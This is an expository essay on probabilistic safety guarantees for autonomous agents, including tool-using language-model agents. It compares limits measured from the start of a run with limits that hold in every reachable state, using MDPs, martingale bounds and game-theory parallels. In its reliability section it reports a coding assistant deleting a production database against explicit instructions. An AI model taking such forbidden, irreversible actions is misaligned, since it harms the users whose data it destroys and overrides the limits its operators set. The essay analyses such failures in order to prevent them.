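# Safety guarantees from the start and from every reachable state

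## Two ways to state a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee for an autonomous agent is an upper limit on the probability that the agent will cause a specified harm. The agent may be a robot, the controller of a power grid, or a language model that carries out tasks with software tools. A guarantee from the start limits the risk as assessed before the agent acts. A guarantee from every reachable state limits the risk again in each situation the agent can reach, including those produced by its own errors or outside disturbances. An agent can satisfy a guarantee from the start and still act badly in rare situations, because they add little to the overall risk.

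### States, actions and policies

Both guarantees are defined in terms of a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice under uncertainty. The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next, including the agent's memory. In each state the agent takes an *action*. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that still matters. A *policy*, usually written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action in each state. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A run begins either in a fixed initial state, s₀, or in a state drawn from an *initial distribution*, μ, which assigns a probability to each possible starting state.

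The *failure set* contains the states that count as harm, which the agent must never enter. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) treats this set as absorbing, meaning that a system that enters it never leaves. This is convenient because failing at some point in the run is then one event with one probability. It also separates failures from errors: an error that the agent can still correct is a state outside the failure set, even if it looks alarming.

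A language-model agent takes some work to describe in this vocabulary because its natural state is the whole transcript of prompts, tool calls and replies so far, which grows without limit. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, replace the transcript with a short list of yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent can write files, whether it is inside a protected directory and whether it has already made an irreversible call. The actions are types of tool call, plus one that halts the run and hands control to a human. This model assumes that once the listed facts and the action are known, the rest of the transcript does not help predict what comes next. If that is only roughly true, and the rest of the transcript can shift the probabilities of the next state by at most η (adding up the changes over all possible next states), their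 bound on the risk over T steps rises by at most Tη/2.

*From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) instead treats the agent's internal representation of the conversation and its observations as the state. Under either approach, the current state can include an earlier mistake, whether in the condition of the files or in the text of the model's context.

### The two formulas

The guarantee from the start is

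P(failure | s₀, π) ≤ δ

where "failure" means that the trajectory enters the failure set at some time, and δ is a number fixed in advance, such as 0.01. Control theorists call such a requirement a chance constraint. The period it covers varies. Baheri and Wei count failures within a bounded task of T steps, while Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, require that a system starting from a given state remain in its safe set for ever, with probability at least 1 − ε.

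Many older methods limit an expected cost instead of a probability. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, point out that such a limit may fail to control rare trajectories with very high costs, since many cheap runs can offset a few ruinous ones. They therefore require the total cost of a run to stay within a budget with high probability. Their runs begin in a state drawn from μ, so the risk they bound is an average over starting states:

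P(failure | μ, π) = Σ μ(s) · P(failure | s, π)

An average of this kind can hide a bad starting state among good ones. Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feasible Actor-Critic* that a limit on the average lets any single state be unsafe and gives no way of knowing which states are unsafe. They instead apply the limit separately to each starting state from which some policy can meet it, though they limit an expected cost rather than a probability of failure.

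The guarantee from every reachable state carries that idea beyond the starting states:

P(failure | s, π) ≤ δ(s) for all s in R

Here the calculation starts from s, regardless of how unlikely s was. To complete the formula, someone must choose the set R of states in which the limit must hold and the limit δ(s) for each of them. R might include only the states that the policy itself can bring about, or also those that a disturbance could produce. If R includes s₀ and δ(s₀) equals δ, the guarantee from every reachable state implies the guarantee from the start, but the converse does not hold.

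The two guarantees can look very similar in writing. In PRISM, a program that checks probabilistic models, `P<0.01 [ F "error" ]` tests whether the probability of ever reaching an error from the initial state is below 1%. To test the same limit from every reachable state, the user writes `filter(forall, P<0.01 [ F "error" ])`. Older versions of PRISM applied the shorter line to all states, which is the stronger requirement.

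A single method can also compute both kinds of number but enforce only one. Baheri and Wei compute an upper bound on the risk from every state on their list, for every number of remaining steps up to T. But they decide which tool calls to permit by comparing only the bound at s₀ with the risk budget.

If the limit is zero, the two guarantees agree on every state the policy can reach. If an agent has some chance of entering a state and some chance of failing from there, its risk from the start is also above zero. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a strict constraint of this sort, which must hold at every time step. The guarantees differ when the limit is above zero, or when R includes states that only a disturbance can produce.

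### Repair or carry on

Suppose an agent handles tasks one at a time, and each task starts in a normal state, N. With probability 0.01 the agent enters an error state, E. Otherwise the task ends safely. For a coding agent, E might be the state just after it has overwritten the wrong file.

Two policies differ only in what the agent does in E. Under one it stops and repairs the damage, which leads to failure with probability 0.1 (the attempt to restore the file may destroy the last good copy, say). Under the other it carries on with the task, which leads to failure with probability 0.5. If no failure follows, the task ends safely. Failure is possible only by way of E, so the risk from the start is a product:

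P(failure | N, repair) = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

P(failure | N, carry on) = 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005

Both policies pass with a limit of 1%, even though carrying on after an error ends in disaster half the time, five times as often as repairing. Even a policy that failed every time it entered E would have a risk of 0.01 from the start, which satisfies P ≤ 0.01. At this error rate, therefore, the guarantee from the start does not restrict what the agent does after an error.

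Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, found the same pattern in a lottery problem that limits how often the player may expect to be broke. If winning is unlikely enough, the best policy under this limit has the winner squander the money, because what happens after a win barely changes that expectation.

Now let the error rate rise from 1% to 20% of tasks, with everything else as before.

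| | Repair | Carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from E | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Risk from N, errors in 1% of tasks | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Risk from N, errors in 20% of tasks | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Both policies now break the 1% limit, though neither has changed. Carrying on breaks it when errors exceed 2% of tasks, and repairing breaks it when they exceed 10%. Each policy's risk from E stays the same, because it doesn't depend on the error rate. A guarantee from every reachable state is attractive in practice mainly because it still holds at E even if the operator is wrong about how often errors occur.

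Applying the limit at every moment of the run, instead of only at the beginning, does not close the gap if the limit applies to an average. *Myopically Verifiable Probabilistic Certificates for Safe Control and Learning* (Wang, Jing and colleagues, 2024) requires the probability of staying safe to be at least 1 − ε at every time, but averages that probability over the states the system might be in at that time. In the example, one step into the task, the agent has finished safely with probability 0.99 and is in E with probability 0.01. The average risk at that moment is still 0.001 or 0.005, depending on the policy, so both policies pass again.

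So the limit has to apply in E itself, but no policy can meet δ(E) = 1%, because even the safest action available there leads to failure with probability 0.1. Ma and colleagues note that guaranteeing safety over the whole state space is impossible in many realistic tasks, since a car that is too close to an obstacle and moving too fast will hit it whatever the driver does. A designer who insists on 1% everywhere must either leave E out of R, and give up any guarantee about what follows an error, or accept that no policy qualifies.

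The alternative is a limit that depends on what is achievable in each state. Several designs for safety filters, monitors that replace an action when it is too dangerous, use such a limit. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives an example in which the best available policy has a 10% risk of harm and a filter set to one half still accepts an action with a 20% risk. Applied to E, that rule gives δ(E) = 0.2, so the filter accepts repairing but rejects carrying on. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a filter that first applies a fixed limit in the current state, ignoring any risk the agent has already run. If no action meets that limit, the filter permits those whose probability of staying safe is within a margin κ of the best available. In E, it would permit only repairing with κ = 0.05 but would also permit carrying on with κ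 = 0.4, so the result depends heavily on the designer's choice of κ.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that a filter with only relative limits, which compares each action with the safest one in the same state, does not guarantee any particular level of risk from the start. In the paper's example, two actions each pass this local test, but a policy that takes both exceeds the overall risk limit of 10%. A designer who uses relative limits and also wants a fixed ceiling on the risk of the whole run therefore needs to set an explicit δ(s₀).

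### Long tasks, errors and disturbances

A longer task is enough to produce the jump from 1% to 20%, even if the agent is no more likely to err at any given step. If it errs with probability 0.01 at each step, independently of the other steps, the probability of at least one error in 22 steps is 1 − 0.99²², or about 0.20. As the task gets longer, what the agent does after an error accounts for more of the total risk.

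Language-model agents already take on tasks much longer than that. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) discussed an estimate that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human expert around 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because the test set contained few tasks of that length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were still rising fast and had become harder to measure.

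Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability. In one incident they cite, a coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database despite instructions that forbade it. Their safety scores separately measure how often an agent breaks a constraint and how severe the harm is when it does. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would obscure the danger of an agent that is safe 99% of the time and causes catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

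Some of the trouble comes from *perturbations*, which are changes of state or action that the policy did not choose. Rabanser and colleagues list ordinary ones, such as a tool that times out, a malformed reply, or a renamed parameter. Perturbations can raise the error rate above what the designer assumed. They can also put the agent straight into E, where the operator faces a risk of 0.1 or 0.5, depending on the policy, rather than the 0.001 or 0.005 originally calculated.

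## Which situations count as reachable

A guarantee from every reachable state depends on the set R of states it covers. In the file-overwriting example, R might contain the error state E because the agent overwrites the wrong file in 1% of tasks, or because another program could do so. Even an agent that never makes this mistake needs to respond sensibly when another program does. Designers can choose among five sets, each containing the one before it. All five exclude the failure set, where the risk is already 1.

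### Five sets of states

The smallest set contains the states that the policy reaches with positive probability. Chong and colleagues include a state s if P(Xₜ = s | s₀, π) > 0 for some time t, where Xₜ is the state at time t. A limit that applies in all these states rules out policies that act recklessly in situations they rarely reach, such as by carrying on in E. The designer can find the set from the policy and the transition probabilities alone. But the set changes whenever the policy does, and it leaves out anything missing from the designer's model of the task.

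A larger set also includes the states the agent can reach if it sometimes deviates from its policy. In *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) study an agent that intends one action and occasionally takes another. For each state and intended action, they list the probability of each action the agent may actually take. For example, it might take the intended action 90% of the time and two others 4% and 6% of the time. Their robot, which builds an arch from blocks, may move the wrong block or put a block in the wrong place, but it makes no errors when it chooses to do nothing. This larger set requires an error model, and the guarantee doesn't cover the consequences of errors missing from that model. Allowing for errors also doesn't provide a guarantee from every state, since Yu and colleagues look for the plan most likely to succeed from the initial state,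 given the possible errors.

The third set adds the situations that a stated list of disturbances or adversaries can cause. In the second half of their paper, Yu and colleagues allow any next state from a permitted set and plan for the worst one. The designer then needs to list what the environment can do, but not how likely each outcome is. For a language-model agent, that list might include failed tool calls, edits by other users, and an inserted history, which is text that a tester places in the context as if the agent had written it. Planning for the worst case can make the agent slow or overcautious, and a disturbance missing from the list can still defeat the guarantee.

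Some control engineers keep the disturbances random but require the limit to hold from every state in a region. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (2026) uses a sample of disturbances to show, with a chosen level of confidence, that a system anywhere in its safe set will still be there one step later with probability at least 1 − ε. The chance of staying for T steps is then at least (1 − ε)ᵀ, or about 0.90 for ε = 0.001 and 100 steps. These bounds hold only while the disturbances come from the sampled distribution.

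The fourth set contains every state that the agent could reach by any sequence of actions, with the same disturbances allowed. It doesn't depend on the policy, so the designer doesn't have to redefine it after retraining the agent. But some actions, such as deleting every backup, can lead to states from which no policy can meet a strict limit. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar distinction in control theory, for controllers that solve a new planning problem at every step. Under *persistent feasibility*, the problem remains solvable as long as the controller always picks the best solution. Under *strong feasibility*, it remains solvable whichever constraint-satisfying solution the controller picks, which matters when the solver runs out of time before it finds the best one.

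The largest set contains all states, including those that no history could produce, such as one with a reply to a tool call that nobody made. A designer who covers all of them doesn't have to work out which states can occur, which helps when the environment is poorly understood. However, the set also includes every state from which harm is already certain, so no limit below 1 on the probability of harm can hold in every state.

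For a language model, even the smallest set is enormous. Models usually turn scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which never gives exactly zero. *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) points out that every string of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) therefore has a nonzero probability. The policy "reaches" the result of every command it could write, even one it would write once in a trillion runs. Other sampling rules can shrink the set. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) describes one, sparsemax, that gives low-scoring tokens a probability of exactly zero.

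Checking the remaining outputs one by one is still impractical. The number of possible outputs grows as |V|ᴸ, where |V| is the vocabulary size and L is the output length (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*). A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰ possible outputs of just ten tokens. A permission system that blocks deletion is a simpler way to shrink the set of reachable states, because the model can't reach the states that follow a deletion, whatever it writes.

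### Zero risk from the start

A state space is countable if its states can be listed one by one. If a policy in such a space has zero risk of failure from s₀, its risk is also zero from every state it reaches with positive probability.

To prove this, take any state s outside the failure set that the policy reaches at some time t with probability p > 0. One way for a run to fail is to be in s at time t and fail afterwards, so

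P(failure | s₀, π) ≥ p · P(failure | s, π)

The left side is zero and p is not, so P(failure | s, π) must be zero. The inequality holds because what happens after s does not depend on how the agent got there. The converse holds because s₀ is itself one of the states reached. Chong and colleagues reach the same conclusion for limits on long-run averages that must hold with probability one. A policy satisfies such a limit at the start exactly when it satisfies it at every reachable state.

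The restriction to countable spaces matters for a robot whose position is a real number, since each exact position may have probability zero. For such a robot, the result holds except on a set of states that the robot has zero probability of entering at any given time. Files and strings of text are countable, so the version for countable spaces is enough for most software agents.

Nazeri and colleagues observe that a language model's probability of producing a harmful output is rarely exactly zero, even after training has made it very small.

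The zero-risk result also does not cover states off the policy's path. For example, a coding agent might never overwrite the wrong file, but have a rule to delete the last backup in E. Its risk from the normal state N is zero because it never applies that rule. But if another program overwrites the file, the agent deletes the backup and the data is lost.

### When some risk is allowed

The same inequality gives a bound when the risk from the start is at most δ. Let P(reach s) be the probability that the agent ever visits s, and follow each run from its first visit. Then

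P(failure | s) ≤ δ / P(reach s)

For δ = 0.01 this gives:

| Chance of ever reaching s | Highest possible risk from s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.02 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 or less | 1 |

A limit at the start protects against failure in common situations but not in rare ones. In the repair-or-carry-on example, the agent reaches E with probability 0.01. If δ is set to each policy's actual risk from N, the bound on the risk from E is 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 for repairing and 0.005/0.01 = 0.5 for carrying on. These bounds equal the actual risks from E because every failing run passes through E. In the lottery problem that Chong and colleagues describe, squandering becomes the best choice once the chance of winning falls below 1 in 11.

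When the state space is very large, this bound gives almost no information about any single state, because nearly every long transcript is so improbable that the bound on its risk is 1. A more useful measure is how often the agent enters any dangerous state.

Let Mₜ be the probability that the run ends in failure, given the state at time t. (If the guarantee covers a fixed number of steps, the state has to include how many are left.) At the start M₀ ≤ δ, and after a failure Mₜ stays at 1. Averaged over the possible next states, the next value equals the present one:

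E[Mₜ₊₁ | Xₜ] = Mₜ

This is the law of total probability, and a process with this property is called a *martingale*. The carry-on policy's average risk is therefore still 0.005 one step into the task. *A Martingale Approach and Time-Consistent Sampling-based Algorithms for Risk Management* (Huynh, Kogan and Frazzoli, 2013) builds a planning method for robots on this property. The tolerated risk can fall near obstacles and rise in open space, as long as it remains a martingale that starts at the original limit.

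Ville's inequality, a result from 1939, limits how often such a process can climb. Koolen, Pérez-Ortiz and Lardy (2025), in *A Generalisation of Ville's Inequality to Monotonic Lower Bounds and Thresholds*, state it for any non-negative process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. The probability that the process ever reaches a threshold is at most its expected starting value divided by the threshold. Applied to the risk of failure, this gives

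P(Mₜ ≥ c for some t) ≤ δ / c

The proof in this case uses the first moment when a run's risk reaches c or more. From that point, the run fails with probability at least c. If a fraction q of runs get that far, at least a fraction qc of all runs fail, so qc ≤ δ. *SCARCE* (2026) proves the general inequality the same way, by stopping the process when it first crosses the threshold. Control engineers also use the inequality to bound the chance that a system leaves its safe set within a given number of steps, as *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) describes.

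With δ = 0.01, at most 2% of runs ever enter a state where the risk is one half or more. This bound doesn't limit how high the risk can be once the agent is in such a state.

The example also attains this bound. For carrying on, c = 0.5 gives 0.005/0.5 = 0.01, and for repairing, c = 0.1 gives 0.001/0.1 = 0.01. Both equal the actual chance of entering E. Koolen and colleagues explain this by showing that, in the worst case, the process either reaches the threshold in a single jump or falls to zero. Here the risk either jumps exactly to its value in E or drops to zero. With c = 0.4, the risk under the carry-on policy would jump past the threshold, and the bound of 0.0125 would be slightly too high.

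A related formula counts near misses. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner (2026), in *The Blown Lead Paradox*, calculate how often a team that loses a match should at some point have looked likely to win. If failure takes the place of winning, their result implies that, among runs that end safely, the share that ever had a risk of c or more is at most

δ/(1 − δ) · (1 − c)/c

provided that c is at least δ and below 1. For the carry-on policy, with its actual risk of 0.005 and c = 0.5, this is about 0.005. One safe run in 200 went through E and was lucky, and an operator who logs only actual harm would miss all of these runs.

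These bounds all apply to the true probability of failure, but a monitor's estimate may behave differently. Pipping-Gamón and Wyner tested the live win probabilities that the broadcaster ESPN publishes. They detected no overall problem in 1,848 American football games, but in 8,276 basketball games they found too many collapses by teams that had seemed almost certain to win. About 6.3% of the basketball games fell in a range that should have contained at most 5%. A safety monitor with the same fault would too often report that the agent was almost certainly safe.

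### The parallel in game theory

Game theorists faced a similar problem with strategies, which are plans for every decision point in a game, including those that play never reaches. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, gives the example of a firm that is considering whether to enter a market, and an incumbent that currently has the market to itself:

```
Entrant
├── Stay out: entrant 0, incumbent 300
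└── Enter
    └── Incumbent
        ├── Collude: entrant 40, incumbent 50
        └── Fight:   entrant −10, incumbent 0
```

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. This game has two. In one, the entrant enters and the incumbent colludes. In the other, the incumbent plans to fight any entry and the entrant stays out. The plan to fight doesn't lower the incumbent's payoff, because the entrant never enters. If the entrant did enter, the incumbent would earn 50 by colluding and nothing by fighting.

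*Subgame perfection* removes the second equilibrium. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, not just in the whole game. A subgame is any part of the game that can be played as a game in its own right. The incumbent's plan to fight resembles a reckless rule for E in an agent that never reaches E, because neither does any harm when assessed from the start.

The economist Reinhard Selten introduced this requirement in 1965 and later found it too weak. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) he proposed a stricter one, now known as *trembling-hand* equilibrium. It requires the strategies to remain best responses when every player has a tiny chance of making each possible mistake. Every trembling-hand equilibrium is subgame perfect, but not every subgame perfect equilibrium meets the stricter requirement.

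Another of Rasmusen's games shows the difference. Smith chooses In or Out, and if Smith chooses In, Jones chooses Up or Down. Jones prefers Up. If Jones is certain to choose Up, Smith does equally well with In or Out, so choosing In is consistent with subgame perfection. But Down would be worse for Smith, so if there is any chance that Jones will choose it by mistake, Smith should choose Out.

The agent in E must also consider further mistakes. A ten-command repair may be safest if the agent carries out every command correctly, but stopping to ask a human may be safer if it might make another mistake. An agent relying on a guarantee from every reachable state can therefore choose the wrong recovery if that guarantee ignores errors after E.

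The parallel with Selten's equilibrium is imperfect in two ways. Selten proved that every finite game in which players forget nothing has at least one trembling-hand equilibrium, since each player only has to do as well as possible, but a fixed safety limit may be impossible to meet, as 1% is in E. Selten also lets the probability of mistakes approach zero, while a real agent keeps making them at some definite rate.

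### What the state of a language-model agent includes

A claim about "every state" can be false simply because the description of the state is incomplete. Suppose that a tester describes a coding agent's state by its context alone, the text that the model reads before its next action. In one particular context, the agent deletes a folder. A backup exists in 99% of the situations that produce this context, and the deletion is then harmless. In the other 1% there is no backup and the data is lost. The tester calculates

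P(failure | context) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

Failure is certain when there is no backup, but the tester may conclude that the risk is at most 1% from every state if no other context has a higher risk. The mistake comes from averaging over a fact the tester can't see, which is whether there is a backup. A limit on the average risk over starting states can hide a bad starting state in the same way.

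The model has access only to its context. Researchers call this kind of problem a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the agent chooses actions based on its observations but the outcome depends on the full state. The risk calculation must therefore include the missing backup, even though the policy may be unable to account for it.

In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in customer-management software, the hidden state includes the customer records, the user's private instructions and the condition of the software that runs the tools. The hidden state of a real workplace is much larger. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) gives the example of a company with millions of files, along with service configurations and system logs, which is generally far too much to fit in a model's context.

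Stored memory also persists outside the context. *Memorix* (2026) describes how it reaches the model. General instruction files load in full before the agent starts work. A rule file in a subfolder takes effect only when the agent opens something in that folder, and ordinary files enter the context only when the agent reads them. Two agents with identical contexts can therefore behave differently a few steps later because of a file that neither has opened yet.

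*StateWise* (2026) measured the effect of changing one memory record in each of 150 cases while keeping the task, the files and all other records the same. With the correct record, agents scored 80.7% and 76.8% on two measures of performance. A corrupted record lowered both scores sharply and led to unsafe actions. Deleting the corrupted record helped only a little, with scores of 45.3% and 35.2%, because the agent then lacked information it needed. A test of every context with correct memories would miss these failures.

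Memory can also make a new task differ from a fresh start. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that errors in an agent's stored runs can affect its later tasks. Stored material can cause problems even when it is correct. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) describes a medical assistant that has accumulated records from earlier patients. When another patient with diabetes asks about medication, the assistant can retrieve information that doesn't apply to that patient, even though no single memory operation has failed.

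*Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) makes memory an explicit part of the state, with its own set of possible values, a rule for updating it and a distribution over its initial contents. Even a guarantee from the start then has to specify which memories the agent may begin with. In *When Errors Become Memories* (2026), restoring a corrupted memory did more to stop an error from spreading than correcting the conversation alone, and doing both nearly eliminated the remaining effect.

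Effects outside the computer are easy to forget because the agent's own files may hold no trace of them. Suppose an agent pays an invoice and then crashes, and an operator restores its files, memory and context to their condition before the payment. If the state covers only those three things, the agent counts as being back at s₀, even though the money has gone and the agent may pay the invoice again.

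The state can leave out the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, while they stay fixed, because they are then part of the policy. Nazeri and colleagues treat a language model as a function with fixed parameters that takes a context and returns the probabilities of the next token. If the provider updates the model during a long task, or the agent can retrain itself, the same context can lead to different actions, and a guarantee for the old weights no longer applies. The designer can either include the weights in the state or restrict the guarantee to one version of the model. Similarly, a designer who cannot cover every possible value of memory, files or outside effects can state which values the guarantee assumes.

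## Chance constraints measured from the start

Most methods for training an agent under a safety limit measure risk from the start of the run. Some limit the average amount of harm, some the chance of harm at each step, and some the chance of any harm during the run. An agent can look safe on one of these measures and dangerous on another.

### Four kinds of limit

The most common limit applies to expected cost. The designer assigns a cost c(s, a) to each action in each state and requires

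E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

where d is the budget and γ is a *discount factor*, which gives later steps less weight if it is below 1. An MDP with a limit of this kind is a *constrained Markov decision process*. A budget of 10 permits a policy under which 1% of runs cost 1,000 and the rest cost nothing. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) measures this problem by averaging the cost of only the worst runs. For the worst 1% here, that average is 100 times the budget.

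The other three limits apply to probabilities:

- A *stepwise chance constraint* requires P(sₜ is unsafe) ≤ ε separately for each time t.
- A *joint chance constraint* requires P(sₜ is unsafe for some t) ≤ δ over the whole run.
- An *almost-sure constraint* is a joint constraint with δ = 0.

Suppose an agent can leave an unsafe state, as when a building gets too warm for an hour. The agent takes 100 steps and is unsafe at each one with probability 0.001. The probability that it is unsafe at least once during the run then depends on how the unsafe steps are distributed across runs.

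| Pattern of unsafe steps | Expected number per run | Risk at each step | Risk of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs have exactly one, at a random time | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Each step is independent of the others | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.095 |
| 0.1% of runs are unsafe throughout | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

These patterns differ only in their joint risk. It can't exceed 0.1, because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (Boole's inequality). The joint risk in the second row is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰.

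Designers often enforce a joint limit of 0.1 over 100 steps by limiting the risk at each step to 0.001, which is sufficient by Boole's inequality. This can be far stricter than necessary. If unsafe steps always occurred in the same runs, as in the last row, a limit of 0.1 at each step would be enough.

Cordiano and colleagues describe a version of the stepwise constraint that applies to the next state, given the current one. If the risk of the next step is at most 0.001 in every safe state, then by the (1 − ε)ᵀ formula from the previous section, the joint risk over 100 steps is at most about 0.095, even if the steps are not independent. But the constraint covers only the next step, so an agent can satisfy it at each step and still reach a state where no action satisfies it.

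### Learning with a multiplier

Standard reinforcement learning adds up costs step by step, whereas a joint chance constraint depends on the whole run. The usual solution is to assign a cost of 1 at the first failure and 0 at every other step. A run's total cost is then 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost equals the probability of failure. The joint chance constraint becomes a limit on the expected undiscounted total cost.

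The next step is to put a price on failure. This price, λ, is called a *multiplier*, and the agent minimises

expected cost + λ · (P(failure) − δ)

Training alternates between two operations. With λ fixed, an ordinary learning algorithm improves the policy. Then, with the policy fixed, the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (P(failure) − δ))

Here α is a step size that shrinks during training. The Lagrange multiplier rises while the policy is too risky and falls when it is safer than necessary. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps rising forever.

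The coding agent that makes an error in 20% of tasks has a risk from the start of 0.02 if it always repairs the damage and 0.10 if it always carries on. Suppose a repair takes two hours, or 0.4 hours per task on average, and the limit is 0.05. At λ = 0 the agent carries on, because this saves time. With α = 20, each round adds 20 × (0.10 − 0.05) = 1 hour to λ, the penalty for a failure. Repairing becomes better once λ passes 5, since 0.4 + 0.02λ is then less than 0.10λ. After that the risk is below the limit and the penalty falls again.

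The penalty on risk therefore hovers around 5, and the agent keeps switching policies. The optimal policy within the limit is a random mixture that carries on after 37.5% of errors and repairs the rest. Its risk of disaster is 0.2 × (0.375 × 0.5 + 0.625 × 0.1) = 0.05. When it carries on after an error, the chance of disaster is 50%. The limit permits this because it applies only to the risk measured at the start.

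### Why the best policy depends on the past

Two robots can be at the same spot, heading for the same target, when one has already hit an obstacle and the other has not. The first robot cannot undo its failure, so the joint constraint no longer affects what it should do, and its best plan may go straight through the obstacle. The second robot still has to avoid the obstacle, so the best action depends on the past as well as the robot's position.

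Cordiano and colleagues solve this by adding a yes-or-no variable to the state that records whether the run has been safe so far. Schmid, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control*, note that an absorbing failure state serves the same purpose. They also report that standard policies sometimes "give up" on safety to save money.

A limit on total cost requires a different kind of memory. If a run must keep its total cost below 10 with high probability, an agent that has already incurred a cost of 9 may need to act differently from one in the same place that has incurred none. The state then has to include how much more cost the agent can incur.

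### Certified learning on a power grid

Lu and Yi use the remaining budget to learn policies that satisfy

P(Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) > d) ≤ δ

when the transition probabilities are unknown. Checking each candidate policy with its own test runs would take too much data, since the number of policies can grow exponentially with the number of states. Their *Bellman distributional certificate* reuses the same data for all of them.

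For a given policy, the certificate is a table with an entry for every state, remaining budget and time. Each entry is an upper bound on the probability that the agent will exceed its budget from there. The algorithm fills in the table backwards from the last step, where the probability is 1 if the budget has run out and 0 otherwise. Each earlier entry is an average of the entries that can follow it, weighted by the probability of moving to each.

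The algorithm has only estimates of those probabilities, so it uses the worst values consistent with the data. It also rounds costs up and the initial budget down, so that rounding can't cause it to miss a violation.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − ζ over the data, the algorithm returns a policy that satisfies the chance constraint and earns close to the best possible reward. The comparison is with policies that beat the limit by a margin ρ, and at least one such policy must exist. The proof also assumes that:

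- there are finitely many states and actions, with known costs and rewards;
- the learner can sample the result of any action in any state;
- each action has at most a fixed number of possible next states;
- a planner can solve the resulting optimisation problem, which may itself be hard.

The guarantee covers runs that begin in a state drawn from μ. As in Baheri and Wei's method, the test uses only the table entries for the start of the run, so a policy can pass even if other entries are very high.

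Lu and Yi tested the method on a simulated 14-node electricity network with a battery. Each of the 176 states combined the battery's charge, the time of day and the level of demand, and the agent had five charging and discharging actions. The constraint allowed the discounted severity of line overloads to exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of runs. Every run started at night with the battery half full.

The method certified no policy with 1,000 or fewer samples for each state and action. With 1,500 samples, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000, it found the best of its 145 candidates in all 60. Every policy it returned met the limit.

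The comparison method limited expected cost. By Markov's inequality, P(C > d) ≤ E[C]/d for any non-negative cost C, so an expected cost of at most 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045 is enough to satisfy the chance constraint. The method returned nothing until it had 20,000 samples for each state and action. With perfect knowledge of the network, however, its reward was 4.455, only 0.2% below the best candidate's 4.464.

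The gap was wider in an artificial problem in which the agent chose between a safe and a risky action in each of eight states. With eight million samples per action, the chance-constrained method earned 4.40 and the expected-cost method 3.91. The only cost was 1 for entering a bad state, and the limit required that the discounted cost exceed 0.50 in at most 13% of runs. With a discount factor of 0.95, that cost shrinks to 0.49 by step 14, so entering the bad state then or later doesn't count as a violation. A designer who wants to prevent late failures as well as early ones shouldn't discount the safety cost.

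### Staying safe for ever

Cordiano and colleagues don't discount the risk of failure over time, and their runs never end. This makes the limit harder to meet, because an agent with a constant risk of 0.001 per step is certain to fail eventually. A limit below 1 can be met only if the chance of a first failure at time t shrinks quickly enough as t grows, for instance because the system settles in the middle of its safe region.

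They use the multiplier method and need a model of how the system moves, including its random disturbances. They assume that the motion and the costs are continuous, that costs are bounded, and that the system has zero probability of landing exactly on the boundary of the safe set. For any given starting state x₀, they then prove that if the multiplier converges to a finite value, the resulting policy satisfies

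P(xₜ is safe for all t | x₀, π) ≥ 1 − ε

Each starting state has its own multiplier, so the guarantee holds for each starting state separately. It doesn't extend to states reached later in the run.

They also conclude that the final policy need not be random. Their proof relies on the risk of successive policies approaching a single value, but the coding agent's risk keeps alternating between 0.02 and 0.10. In such problems, a designer should either allow a random policy or accept a fixed one that is safer but more expensive.

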